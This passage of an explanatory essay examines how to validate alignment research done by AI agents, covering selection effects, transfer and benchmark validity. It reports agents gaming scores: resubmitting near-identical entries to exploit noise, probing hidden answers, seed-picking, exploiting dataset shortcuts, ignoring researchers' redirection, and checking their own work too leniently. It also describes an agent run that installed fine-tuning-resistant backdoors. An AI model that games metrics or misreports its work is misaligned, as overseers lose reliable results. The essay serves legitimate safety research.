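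A held-out set offers no protection if the system uses it to decide what to report. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 five finished projects and altered the test scores so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The system chose that project in 49% of 200 trials, but never chose it when given the original scores.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

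*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, published in August 2026, shows what agents do once they notice the noise. In a typical run at Arcadia Impact, four to six Claude agents receive a task and a description of the metric that will score them. They work for about 16 hours and make a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. A held-out metric scores every submission, a leaderboard ranks them, and the agents can read one another's work.

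Reading all of this takes a person a long time, so the researchers rely mainly on check-ins. They copy an agent's conversation partway through the run and ask the copy what its goal is and whether it would behave differently without a competition. Another model then rates how closely the agent's goal and behaviour match what the researchers wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100.

In one run, the agents had to teach a model invented groups of associated items, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the rest of a group when shown part of it. They were scored on the model's accuracy on held-out data, provided that it stayed coherent. The researcher in charge thought the run had gone well, and the scores had improved steadily. But the best score so far can never fall, and it would climb even if every method were equally good.

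The check-ins revealed several lapses that the researcher had missed. One agent had abandoned its own run to copy a rival. Another had dismissed the public metric as uninformative and was optimising the held-out score directly. A third had decided that the differences among its best submissions were mostly noise. Since the final ranking would use its highest score, it made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row. It admitted that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition. In the example with 200 questions, ten independent draws would add about 5 points to a method's best score without changing the method.

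These lapses didn't spoil the run as a whole, according to the post. The researchers worry more about how easy the lapses were to miss. Someone who already believes a run went well will tend to ask an AI to search the logs for evidence of success.

In the best run, the agents had to install a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) that would survive further fine-tuning without harming the model's general ability. The evaluator put each submission through a fixed round of fine-tuning and then tested both properties. The agents reached the top of the scale almost at once, so the metric could no longer measure improvement. They then designed harder tests for themselves and eventually found a way to install backdoors that random fine-tuning doesn't remove. A rerun with one fewer agent went much the same way.

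The researchers think these agents did better because they couldn't optimise for the score and were free to pursue the purpose of the task. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two runs of a single task, and that task may have suited the agents. Agents that write their own tests can also write tests that favour their own methods, so a result like this still needs a test written by someone else.

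In the remaining run, the agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that its opinions were spreading to the researchers who use it. Language models scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the text had hardly changed. The agents had found that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so they kept resubmitting it, hoping for a lucky score.

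The researchers tried to stop this by asking for new ideas, changing the scoring weights, and finally supplying a human-written draft. Each time, the agents went back to resubmitting. They prioritised their original instructions to maximise the score over the later requests. A rerun with a different Claude model, 16 hours instead of 6, and no interventions produced the same behaviour. The post concedes that the task may have encouraged it, because a fixed conclusion could have suggested to the agents that misrepresentation was acceptable.

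The check-ins also showed that the researcher had judged the rerun too harshly. The researcher had dismissed it entirely, but one agent, after restarting with a fresh context, had begun to collect and analyse posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. When that agent later lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to trying to raise its score.

A check-in is only a self-report. The agent can lie in it, and a question that mentions the competition may prompt the agent to blame the competition. The submissions are better evidence because a simple program can count near-duplicates without relying on anyone's opinion. But they get harder to read as a run goes on. Late in the backdoor run, one agent said that its result "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". This may describe sound work, but a person would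 have to work out the agent's private vocabulary to check.

Other groups have seen similar behaviour. Anthropic reports that agents exploited the scoring in its weak-to-strong study, and it measured how often agents cheated in the ten-fault study.

### What each check can catch

Chen and colleagues lock the write-up before training, which keeps the agent from revising its reasoning afterward. But an agent can still lock two hundred write-ups and draw attention to one, so readers also need to know how many attempts it made. Chen and colleagues show this by plotting every attempt.

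Preregistration means publicly filing the plan for an experiment before running it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that researchers could otherwise make after seeing the results, such as the model version, the number of samples, the outcome measure and which runs to exclude. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can run a released model immediately, so a researcher could do the experiment first and register the plan afterwards. The paper proposes registering a plan for the next model before its release. This prevents a secret trial run, but it makes a failure harder to interpret, because the new model may simply respond differently from earlier ones.

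A sandbox allows a simpler solution, in which the platform blocks training until the agent has filed its plan. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that an automatic call from the experimental pipeline is enough to register each hypothesis.

A frozen plan doesn't help if the code doesn't follow it, so another agent should compare the two. That agent needs to see more than the paper. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that a reviewer who sees only the text couldn't tell if every supporting experiment were fabricated. Luo and colleagues had an AI auditor look for four kinds of flaw, including data leakage and selective reporting, in a sample where half the projects were flawed. Given only the paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. With the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%, though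 it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

Reviewers are also better at noticing what is wrong than what is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were deletions from the original text. An agent that leaves out its two hundred failed attempts makes the same kind of omission, which is a good reason to have the platform count attempts automatically rather than rely on a reviewer to ask. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the catch rates may overstate how well systems that object to everything review papers.

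The reviewer should also work from the original plan. An agent in Lee and colleagues' study left four of its planned experiments out of the script that launched the runs. It then built its completeness check from the same script, so the check showed all 41 runs as finished. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 agent records by hand and found agents being too lenient with their own work in 58 of them.

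Re-implementation goes further by having a separate agent build the method from scratch, using only the written account, and train a new model, which the evaluator then scores. This catches steps that the first agent never wrote down and bugs that helped to produce the result. For example, it would expose the bug that happened to keep the flattery method from making the model stubborn. It would also give agents a reason to write clearly, since another agent would have to follow their account. But a failed rebuild doesn't show whether the method is flawed or the second agent made a mistake. A successful rebuild can also mislead if both agents run on the same model and fill a gap in the account with the same guess.

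Code review and re-implementation can both approve a method that was merely lucky. Part of the luck may lie in the training itself. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples, and the same recipe can produce a better or worse model with a different seed. To compare two methods, Zeng and colleagues calculate the number of independent runs that each one needs:

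N ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

Here Δ is the true difference between the methods, τ is the standard deviation in true quality from one run to the next, and σ is the standard deviation of the scoring noise. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Zeng and colleagues found that new methods in nine papers on self-improving agents typically beat their strongest rival by 3.4 points. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 5 to 23 runs of each method, depending on which of their four benchmarks is used. Scoring each model more thoroughly reduces σ but not τ.

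*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that a few attempts are enough to select one good model, if someone first checks that it followed the rules, but that ranking the set-ups that produce the models takes tens of runs. In either case, the agent must report every seed. Among the GPT models in Shi and colleagues' records, the most common form of cheating was rerunning one recipe with different seeds and keeping the best score.

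A final test on untouched data removes the selection effect, however many methods the agent tried, as long as nobody uses the result to choose among the methods. If researchers run ten equally good finalists on a new 200-question test and report the best score, that score will be about 5 points too high on average. The test also needs to be large, because a single score has a margin of error of about 7 points either way on 200 questions and about 2 points on 2,000.

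Holding back a final test doesn't stop agents from wasting effort. In the experiment with three sets of images, the agent still spent its last 13 submissions trying different random seeds against the visible score. The held-back set kept this from inflating the final result.

When there is no fresh data to use, *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes replaying the agent many times on random subsets of the existing data to estimate how strongly its choice of analysis depends on whether the result looks favourable. The researcher can then correct the reported statistics for that tendency. This is feasible because an agent, unlike a human scientist, can easily repeat a study many times with no memory of earlier attempts. The paper also warns against relying on the agents' own caution, which is sometimes real but offers no statistical guarantee.

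New questions for testing the flattery method are easy to write, and each model takes only half an hour to train. A team could have another agent rebuild the winning method from its write-up, use it to train ten models with different seeds, and score each model once on 2,000 new questions. Training all ten would take about five hours on one processor.

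## Transfer: whether a result holds outside the setting where it was found

Suppose the flattery method passes those checks. An agent has rebuilt it from the write-up, all ten models flatter less, and the gain holds on 2,000 new questions. The result then has internal validity: the training caused the improvement in that model on that kind of question. It may still not hold for the company's commercial assistant, which is a far larger model with a different training history, and whose users' messages don't read like the benchmark questions.

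Whether the result extends to that assistant is a question of external validity, which *Experimental Localism and External Validity* (Guala, 2003) distinguishes from internal validity. When an experimenter attributes an effect to some factor, the result is internally valid if the factor actually causes the effect in the experimental setting. It is externally valid if the factor also causes the effect in other circumstances of interest.

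A claim that a result transfers has to specify the setting in which it is supposed to hold. Guala argues that scientists can do little about a general worry that a result may fail outside the laboratory, but that they can investigate whether it holds for a specific target, such as patients with a certain disease. The claim "this method reduces flattery" is therefore incomplete without a target, such as "in our assistant, after our usual training".

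### Four steps away from the sandbox

A method that an agent finds on a small model may have to survive four changes before it is any use in a product.

- New examples: the task and the source of the data stay the same, and only the questions are fresh. The 2,000 new flattery questions are a test of this kind.
- New tasks: the method moves to a different problem with its own data, for instance from users who dispute a fact to users who want praise for a poem.
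- New models: researchers apply the same recipe to a larger model or to one from another developer. In the ten-fault study, Chen and colleagues' gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.
- Production training: the developer builds the method into its own training system, with its own data and with other stages of training before and after.

Passing one of these tests is only weak evidence that a result will pass the others. A recipe may work on a much larger model and still fail when the original small model is tested on code instead of chat. A trial in production is the most relevant test for a company, but it usually changes the data, the model and the training system at once, so a failure is hard to interpret.

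### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In the weak-to-strong study, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues tested agents' methods on new examples, on new tasks and in production training. They report no separate test on a new model. The model changed only in the production trial, where the data and the training system changed too. In the main task, a model had to pick the better of two replies to a user. The teacher, a half-billion-parameter model called Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, labelled the training examples, often wrongly. The student that had to learn from those labels was Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model not yet fine-tuned to answer well.

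A student that copied its teacher perfectly would copy the mistakes too. The hope is that the larger model already has a better sense of what makes a good reply, and that imperfect labels are enough to bring it out. Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on held-out data, and the ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches after training on the true labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points between them, a PGR of 0.23, and one that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

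A student with a PGR of 1 in this example would still get one question in five wrong. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR. The measure magnifies noise when the gap is narrow. One percentage point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05 in the example, but would change it by 0.2 if the ceiling were 65%. Wen and colleagues chose two models with a substantial gap between them.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The agents worked 800 hours in total, far more than two people could in a week, and they could send predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that these unlimited submissions effectively made the test set a validation set, so the 0.97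 includes some selection effect. The improvement is still too large to be explained by a few lucky scores.

Much of the progress depended on giving each agent its own vague starting direction. Without one, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Those agents still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic. Giving agents a large pool of specific ideas also worked much worse than vague directions, partly because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice.

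One of the simpler methods the agents found, with a PGR of 0.68, first trains the student on the half of the examples that the teacher labeled more confidently, going through them twice. The student then goes through the whole set three times, with each example changing its parameters by about half as much as before. Confident labels are more likely to be right, so the student learns the reliable pattern first, and the smaller changes stop the doubtful labels from erasing it.

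One of the more elaborate methods, which reached 0.93, trained sixteen copies of the student and combined their answers. It rewarded each copy for choosing the same reply regardless of the order in which the two replies appeared. Checking this consistency doesn't require knowing which reply is better.

Wen and colleagues had worried that the agents would keep adding tricks until a method worked only on the data used to develop it. The methods did grow more complex early on, but later the scores kept rising while complexity stayed about the same.

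### What transferred

Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat task to two new tasks, judging whether maths solutions were correct and judging whether computer programs were correct. They adjusted numerical settings for the new data but did not add or remove any components. The better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code.

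The 0.94 is good evidence that the best method works on more than chat replies. Its 0.47 on code was about double the best human-tuned method's score on that task. However, these tests changed the task but not the models, and two methods are a small sample. Adjusting the settings could also be a problem in practice, because it normally requires scoring results against true answers, which people supervising a system more capable than themselves may not have.

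The method that failed on code relied heavily on the student's judgement before training, and this judgement was much weaker for programs than for maths. Someone could have measured that weakness in advance.

For the production trial, Wen and colleagues switched to Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial Anthropic model, and to comparisons of chat replies from the company's own training. The score on a held-out evaluation improved by half a point, which is within the noise.

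Anthropic's summary says the production trial tested the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reported that the best method had no statistically significant effect in production. According to the technical write-up, the trial tested a different method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task. Neither of Anthropic's accounts gives a production result for the method that scored 0.97.

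The method in the trial tries to correct the teacher's labels before the student trains on them. It asks the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several phrasings and both orders. It also estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then combines the two opinions. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, the teacher picks B, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this one. The chance that A is better is then

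(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

so the corrected label favours A. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method runs the correction again using the student's own predictions.

If the strong model had given A only a 51% chance, the same sum would come to about 0.41, and the label would still favour B. A strong model with no clear preferences leaves the teacher's mistakes in place. According to Wen and colleagues, this happened in production, where the base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited its preferences poorly, because they had it answer "A" or "B" immediately. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences.

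The explanation follows directly from how the method works and would account for a gain close to zero. Letting the model reason before it chooses and counting how many labels change would be an easy test, but Wen and colleagues did not run it. Alternatively, the production labels may have contained fewer mistakes to correct, or the method may work better on a four-billion-parameter model than on a large one. Running it on Sonnet 4 with the original chat data, and on the small student model with the production data, would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the data.

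Wen and colleagues also conclude more broadly that agents tend to come up with ideas that exploit features of the particular data and models they worked with. Their evidence for a general tendency is weak, because both failures, on code and in production, involved a method that relied on the strong model's predictions before it was trained on the task. It may even have been the same method both times, since they don't name the one that failed on code.

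Small testbeds can also make a useful method look like a failure. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, mostly failed on the small models, as did putting examples in the prompt instead of retraining. Wen and colleagues think these approaches might work on more capable models. An agent that searches only on small models would discard them, so they would never reach a later transfer test.

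### The extrapolator's circle

To predict whether a method will transfer, researchers need to know whether the target resembles the testbed in the ways that matter to the method. But they usually use a testbed because the target is hard to study. Trott discusses this problem in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* by reviewing *Across the Boundaries*, a book by the philosopher Daniel Steel.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from a mould that grows on food. It causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. To decide whether people are more like rats or mice, scientists would seem to need to know what aflatoxin does in people, but if they knew that, they wouldn't need the animals. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

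In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi (2019) distinguishes three levels at which two populations can differ. A relevant factor may be more common in one population, it may have a stronger or weaker influence there, or the causal link may be missing from one of them. The method that starts with the teacher's confident labels could fail at any of these levels. On the new data, the teacher might be confident less often, its confidence might be less closely related to whether it is right, or the two might be unrelated.

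Weak-to-strong supervision has its own extrapolator's circle. A team can easily count the confident labels, but it needs true labels to check whether they are right. If it had enough true labels, it could train the student on them directly and wouldn't need the weak teacher.

The circularity is seldom complete, however, and *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi, 2021) treats it as a matter of degree. The more researchers have to learn about the target, the less the original experiment contributes to their conclusion. An extrapolation therefore succeeds only if it answers their question with adequate justification and sufficient accuracy, and if the original experiment still makes a real difference to the conclusion or to their confidence in it.

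In the weak-to-strong case, experts might correctly label two hundred examples, which is far too few to train a good student but enough to show whether the teacher's confident answers are right more often than its less confident ones. Most of the reason to expect the method to work would still come from the sandbox study, whereas almost none of it would if the experts could label fifty thousand examples.

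### Ways around the circle

Some scientists assume that a result carries over unless they have a compelling reason to doubt it. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, accepts this when an effect is enormous, as with parachutes, which don't need a separate trial for each group of people. Elsewhere the rule leads to many bad inferences, because there are usually some reasons for doubt but rarely compelling ones. Trott adds that the rule makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least, since they can't name differences they haven't discovered. The method behind the agents' 0.97 recovered less than half the gap on code, so even an effect that large did not fully carry over.

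A more careful approach is to extrapolate only when the two systems are similar in all relevant respects. Reiss objects that animals never meet this standard, which is why scientists experiment on them and not on people. A small model chosen because it takes little compute to retrain doesn't meet it either. In later work Guala asks only for similarity in the respects currently known to be relevant. This is workable if researchers know enough about what is relevant, but Wen and colleagues didn't foresee how agents would exploit their data.

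Steel's own solution, comparative process tracing, is to work out the chain of causes in the model system and then compare only selected stages of it with the target. The best stages are late ones through which any effect must pass, because earlier differences that matter will show up there. For example, mice, rats and people all process aflatoxin similarly at first, but in the next phase mice detoxify it very effectively, while rats and people don't. Human cells in the laboratory also showed the same type of DNA damage as the cells of living rats. Scientists could therefore conclude that the rat was a better model for people than the mouse, without tracing the entire process in people or giving anyone aflatoxin. In *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, Guala called Steel's account the best analysis of extrapolation so far.

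The method Anthropic tried on Sonnet 4 suits this approach well because it can affect the student only by changing the labels. A team could run the correction on the production data, count how many labels change, and have people check a sample of the changes. If hardly any labels change, there's no reason to pay for the training. If many change for the better, the team has a good reason to go ahead, though it still can't be sure that the larger model will benefit.

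Khosrowi doubts that process tracing helps much with such predictions in economics. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the contaminated food, and the question was whether it had caused their cancers. A government considering a new policy has not yet adopted the policy whose effect it wants to predict, so the late stages of the process haven't happened and can't be compared.

Some training methods have the same difficulty. When a method works by changing the order of the examples, there are no altered labels to inspect, so the trained model is the first late-stage result that researchers can examine. But a developer can copy its model, train the copy and delete it, which no government can do with a population, though the cost of computing limits how often the developer can do this with a large model.

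People can also change the target to match the laboratory. Guala takes this idea from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who argued that Louis Pasteur's anthrax vaccine worked only on farms where people reproduced his laboratory's practices. Economists did something similar when they designed auctions for mobile-phone licences and tested the rules in a laboratory before anyone used them in a real sale. An AI company has more control over its training system than Pasteur had over farms, and could rebuild part of it to resemble the sandbox, but it can't make its customers behave like the scripted users.

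Reiss thinks researchers should start with a claim about the target and ask what evidence would support it or rule out the alternatives, rather than start by asking how to extrapolate. Suppose a result in the model system is correct with probability q, and the step from there to the target succeeds with probability r. Using the model system is worthwhile only if q × r is greater than the probability that the best direct study of the target would be right. If r is 0.85 and that probability is 0.70, q has to be above about 0.82.

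In Reiss's scheme, animal experiments can still suggest what to look for in people. Rats and mice that breathed vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, developed a very rare liver cancer. When doctors later found the same cancer in people exposed to the chemical, its rarity made other explanations unlikely. The animal experiments had made the hypothesis more specific, but the evidence about people came from the human cases.

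Reiss's advice seems right for today's commercial models. A developer can treat the agents' leaderboard as a list of candidates and try the best ones on a copy of the real model, as Anthropic did with one of them. The advice is harder to follow for the problem that motivated the weak-to-strong study, which is how people can supervise a system more capable than they are on tasks where they can't check its answers. Researchers can't study that situation directly, so they have to extrapolate from cases where the true answers are available.

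### Shortcuts that survive a new test

The agents used chat data to search for methods because that task was the hardest to exploit. On maths and code, they found many ways to score well without using either the teacher's labels or the student's own ability.

Some agents found shortcuts in the data. Each maths problem came with several proposed solutions, and one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. For the coding task, Wen and colleagues had collected programs from a variety of language models so that no single model's style would give the answers away. One agent grouped the programs by the model that had probably written them, then found which groups contained more correct programs. Agents also wrote and ran tests for the programs. Testing is normally a good way to check a program, but here it defeated the purpose of the task, which was to imitate a supervisor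 who can't check the answer directly.

Other exploits used the scores. Agents trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the one that happened to score highest, and used it to train the next generation. They also worked out some of the hidden answers by making small changes to their submissions and seeing how the score changed. Limiting submissions stopped these exploits only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same exploits.

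Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these exploits, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used exploits.

Methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also scored well on the out-of-distribution tests, even though such tests are meant to catch methods that have merely learned the quirks of their training data. The maths test used problems from the AIME, an American competition for school students, and the coding test used only harder problems.

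The shortcut probably still worked because the new tests made the problems harder without changing how the researchers assembled the candidate solutions. A method that works only on easy problems would fail these tests. But if several models attempt a competition problem and the most common answer is still usually right, choosing that answer will still score well.

A simple method can also be overfitted to the setting where it was found, though it may seem less likely to be than a method with twenty components. "Choose the most common answer" is about as simple as a method can be, but it works only where the most common answer is usually correct.

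Researchers have to know about a shortcut to build a test that exposes it. They had no reason to include maths problems on which the most common answer was wrong until somebody noticed the pattern in the data. This is another form of the extrapolator's circle, in which choosing the right test requires some of the knowledge that the test was meant to provide.

Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents work on several tasks and datasets during the search, then testing the results on entirely new ones. A shortcut can fail on a completely different task even if nobody has identified it. For example, choosing the most common answer is useless for judging which of two chat replies is better. A new dataset protects less against shortcuts if the same team builds it in the same way. Two tasks on very different subjects could still share a shortcut if both use solutions written by the same set of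 models.

### Do human findings transfer any better?

A defender of research agents could reply that such failures are normal, since human researchers also find methods that work on one dataset and fail on the next. Drug developers expect so many failures that they test in stages. Guala describes them as testing first on animals, then on people in ideal conditions, and then on patients in more realistic ones.

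Even a well-established finding from human research may hold only in a narrow range of settings. Economists found that many people will choose one lottery over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. The effect persisted when experimenters had people repeat the task or let traders profit from the inconsistency, but combining the two conditions almost eliminated it. Guala concludes that the experiments that nearly eliminated the effect apply to markets with both features, but not to housing, where most people buy or sell only once or twice in their lives.

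The weak-to-strong study gives the defender some support. The human methods did poorly on code, even though researchers had tuned them for that task. The agents' best method, which came from a different task, recovered about twice as much of the gap. Anthropic evaluated only one idea in production, so there is no human method to compare with the agents' failure, and the trial doesn't show that agents' findings transfer worse than people's.

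There is still reason to expect agents' results to transfer less often than people's. Nine agents can spend 800 hours raising a single score, and the longer anyone does that, the more likely they are to find methods that score well only in that setting. A person usually tries fewer ideas, and often has reasons for choosing them that don't come from the dataset. Wen and colleagues say they can still understand the agents' methods, in far less time than it would take to invent them. So for now, people can ask what each method depends on and whether the new setting has it. Wen and colleagues expect this to become harder if developers reward agents only for results.

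Transfer is harder to check when there are more findings. If one method in five transfers, a laboratory that produces ten methods a year can test them all in production and keep about two. If agents produce a thousand, about two hundred may transfer, but the laboratory won't know which until it tests them, and each production test takes far more computing than a run on a small model. Checks on other small models and tasks take less computing and can shorten the list. Reiss warns, however, that increasingly realistic experiments may not converge on the truth about the target, because causes can interact. A method might work on a large model with sandbox data and on a small model with production data, yet fail on a large model with production data.

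It is normal for findings not to transfer, so it is fair not to blame the agents when theirs don't. For the same reason, it is reasonable to start with lower expectations of a finding that hasn't been tested outside its original setting, as doctors do with a drug that has worked only in mice.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by letting agents search on a model close to the one they intend to release. In a small trial by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, so the results didn't have to transfer from a small model to a large one. But that early version hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training, and in a real release the gains would still have to persist through the remaining training.

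## Benchmarks: whether a score measures the property it is named for

A result can pass every transfer test and still measure the wrong property. Suppose a flattery benchmark keeps only the questions that a model answers correctly, has the user object each time, and scores the share of answers the model sticks to. Training that stops the model from ever reconsidering would raise this score to 100%. The gain would carry over to a second benchmark of the same design and to a larger model, because stubbornness transfers as well as honesty does. The harm would appear only when the model was wrong and the user was right. If the untrained model accepted 80 of 100 valid corrections and the trained model accepted none, users would be worse off, but neither benchmark would detect this because neither includes such cases.

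Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named for. Psychologists developed the idea because they can't observe traits such as personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to language models by separating the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the claim. In a test of flattery, for example, the phenomenon is flattery, the task is responding to an objection, and the metric is the share of answers the model keeps. The claim that the model flatters less doesn't follow from a higher share, because a more stubborn model would also keep more of its answers.

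*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom. A test is valid for a property only if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. That validity can disappear once someone starts optimising the score. A thermometer measures a room's temperature until somebody who wants a higher reading holds a match under it. Likewise, a benchmark might rank ordinary models correctly but mislead after an agent has tried 150 ways to raise the score.

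### What the reviews found

Bean and colleagues had 29 specialists review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, a common problem for alignment properties such as harmlessness. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended property, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. More than a quarter took at least some questions from convenient sources. For instance, competition problems for students without calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

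Most of the safety benchmarks surveyed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) also tested the model in isolated single exchanges (143 benchmarks, or 68%). An automated labeller or another language model typically judges each reply.

*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) describes a "representativeness gap" between the scenarios in a benchmark and those in real use. Suppose a model holds firm in 95% of single exchanges but only 50% of long conversations. A benchmark of single exchanges will score it at 95%, but if its real use is split evenly between the two, it will hold firm in only 72.5% of cases.

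Two benchmarks that measure the same property should rank models in roughly the same order. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that shared a label often agreed only weakly. In some cases a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement better than a shared label did. BBQ's accuracy score is often the only bias result companies report for a new model, but it ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests.

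Weak agreement between bias benchmarks means that a good result on one is poor evidence of how the model would do on another. It doesn't prove that either benchmark is bad, since the two may cover different parts of a broad concept.

Even a single benchmark can mix several properties. Stewart and colleagues examined HarmBench, which Chen and colleagues used in their jailbreak runs. It has 400 prompts designed to elicit harmful behavior. About half are direct requests, a quarter are requests inside a longer context, and a quarter are requests to reproduce copyrighted text. If a model complied with every copyright request, teaching it to refuse only those would raise its score by 25 points without making it any less willing to help with a cyberattack.

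Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain how 81 models did on each HarmBench prompt. They hid a fifth of the results and used statistical models to predict them. The best model with a single tendency gave the true outcomes a typical probability of about 72%. A model with separate tendencies for direct, contextual and copyright requests raised this to about 77%, despite having fewer adjustable parameters. The HarmBench score therefore seems to combine at least a few tendencies, at least for these 81 models.

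Other evidence suggests that alignment is more unified. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports that scores on 37 alignment behaviours share a general factor, meaning models that do well on some tend to do well on the others. But general factors need careful interpretation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor in a large set of capability scores was mostly a proxy for model size. Size may explain less about alignment, because on at least one benchmark honesty doesn't track general capability.

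Even a real general factor would only describe how existing models differ. An agent might still find a new way to raise one score without changing the properties that correlate with it in those models. The ten-fault study directly tests whether this happens.

### How the ten-fault study chose and combined its benchmarks

For each of the ten faults, Chen and colleagues chose an open model of two to seven billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. The table shows how much of the gap to a perfect score the best method closed, and which larger model they later tried a leading method on.

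| Fault | Behaviour to reduce | Model trained | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Qwen, 4B |
| Deception | Stating what it knows to be false, under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | Gemma, 9B |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | Qwen, 4B |
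| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 67% | Olmo, 7B |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Phi, 14B |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 57% | Phi, 14B |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | Phi, 14B |
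| Hallucination | Making claims that the given source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Llama, 8B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Phi, 14B |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | Qwen, 4B |

Each percentage is a geometric mean over several benchmarks. Fractions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 average 0.5 but have a geometric mean of zero, and raising the third to 0.01 lifts the geometric mean to about 0.18. An agent therefore gains most by working on its weakest benchmark, which makes it harder to win by exploiting the quirks of one test.

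The combined figure still hides large differences between benchmarks. On sycophancy, the winning method closed 68% of the gap on a benchmark about giving feedback and 33% on one built from people's accounts of their personal conflicts. The combined 26% implies that it closed only about 8% on the third benchmark, which tests whether a user's stated belief sways the model's answers. Of the three, that benchmark is the closest to the study's own definition of sycophancy. Someone who reads "26% less sycophancy" would expect more improvement on that benchmark than the model showed.

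Chen and colleagues admitted a benchmark only after inspecting about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by hand. They checked that the labels were right and that the responses showed the intended behaviour rather than confusion about the task. This catches gross errors but often misses uncommon ones. If 3% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 25 examples would contain no errors almost half the time.

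Each fault also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. It used new scenarios, a new subject or a new format, but the researchers required it to involve the same mechanism as the fault's other benchmarks. For deception, that mechanism was lying under pressure rather than lying on instruction. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten faults.

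Methods also improved the larger models, which had between 1.8 and 4.7 times as many parameters. In four of the ten cases, including the one at 4.7 times, the larger model came from a different developer's family. The methods therefore probably did not rely on oddities of a single model. But if the original benchmarks and the held-out one share a flaw, such as treating every refusal as safe, a method that exploits it will pass regardless of the model's size.

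### Petri audits

The study's best check on the benchmarks is Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model audits another. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gets a short description of the fault and invents a scenario to bring it out. It then talks to the target model for one, three or five turns. A judge, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. In a jailbreak audit, for example, a clear refusal scores 1 and concrete help with something harmful scores 8 or more.

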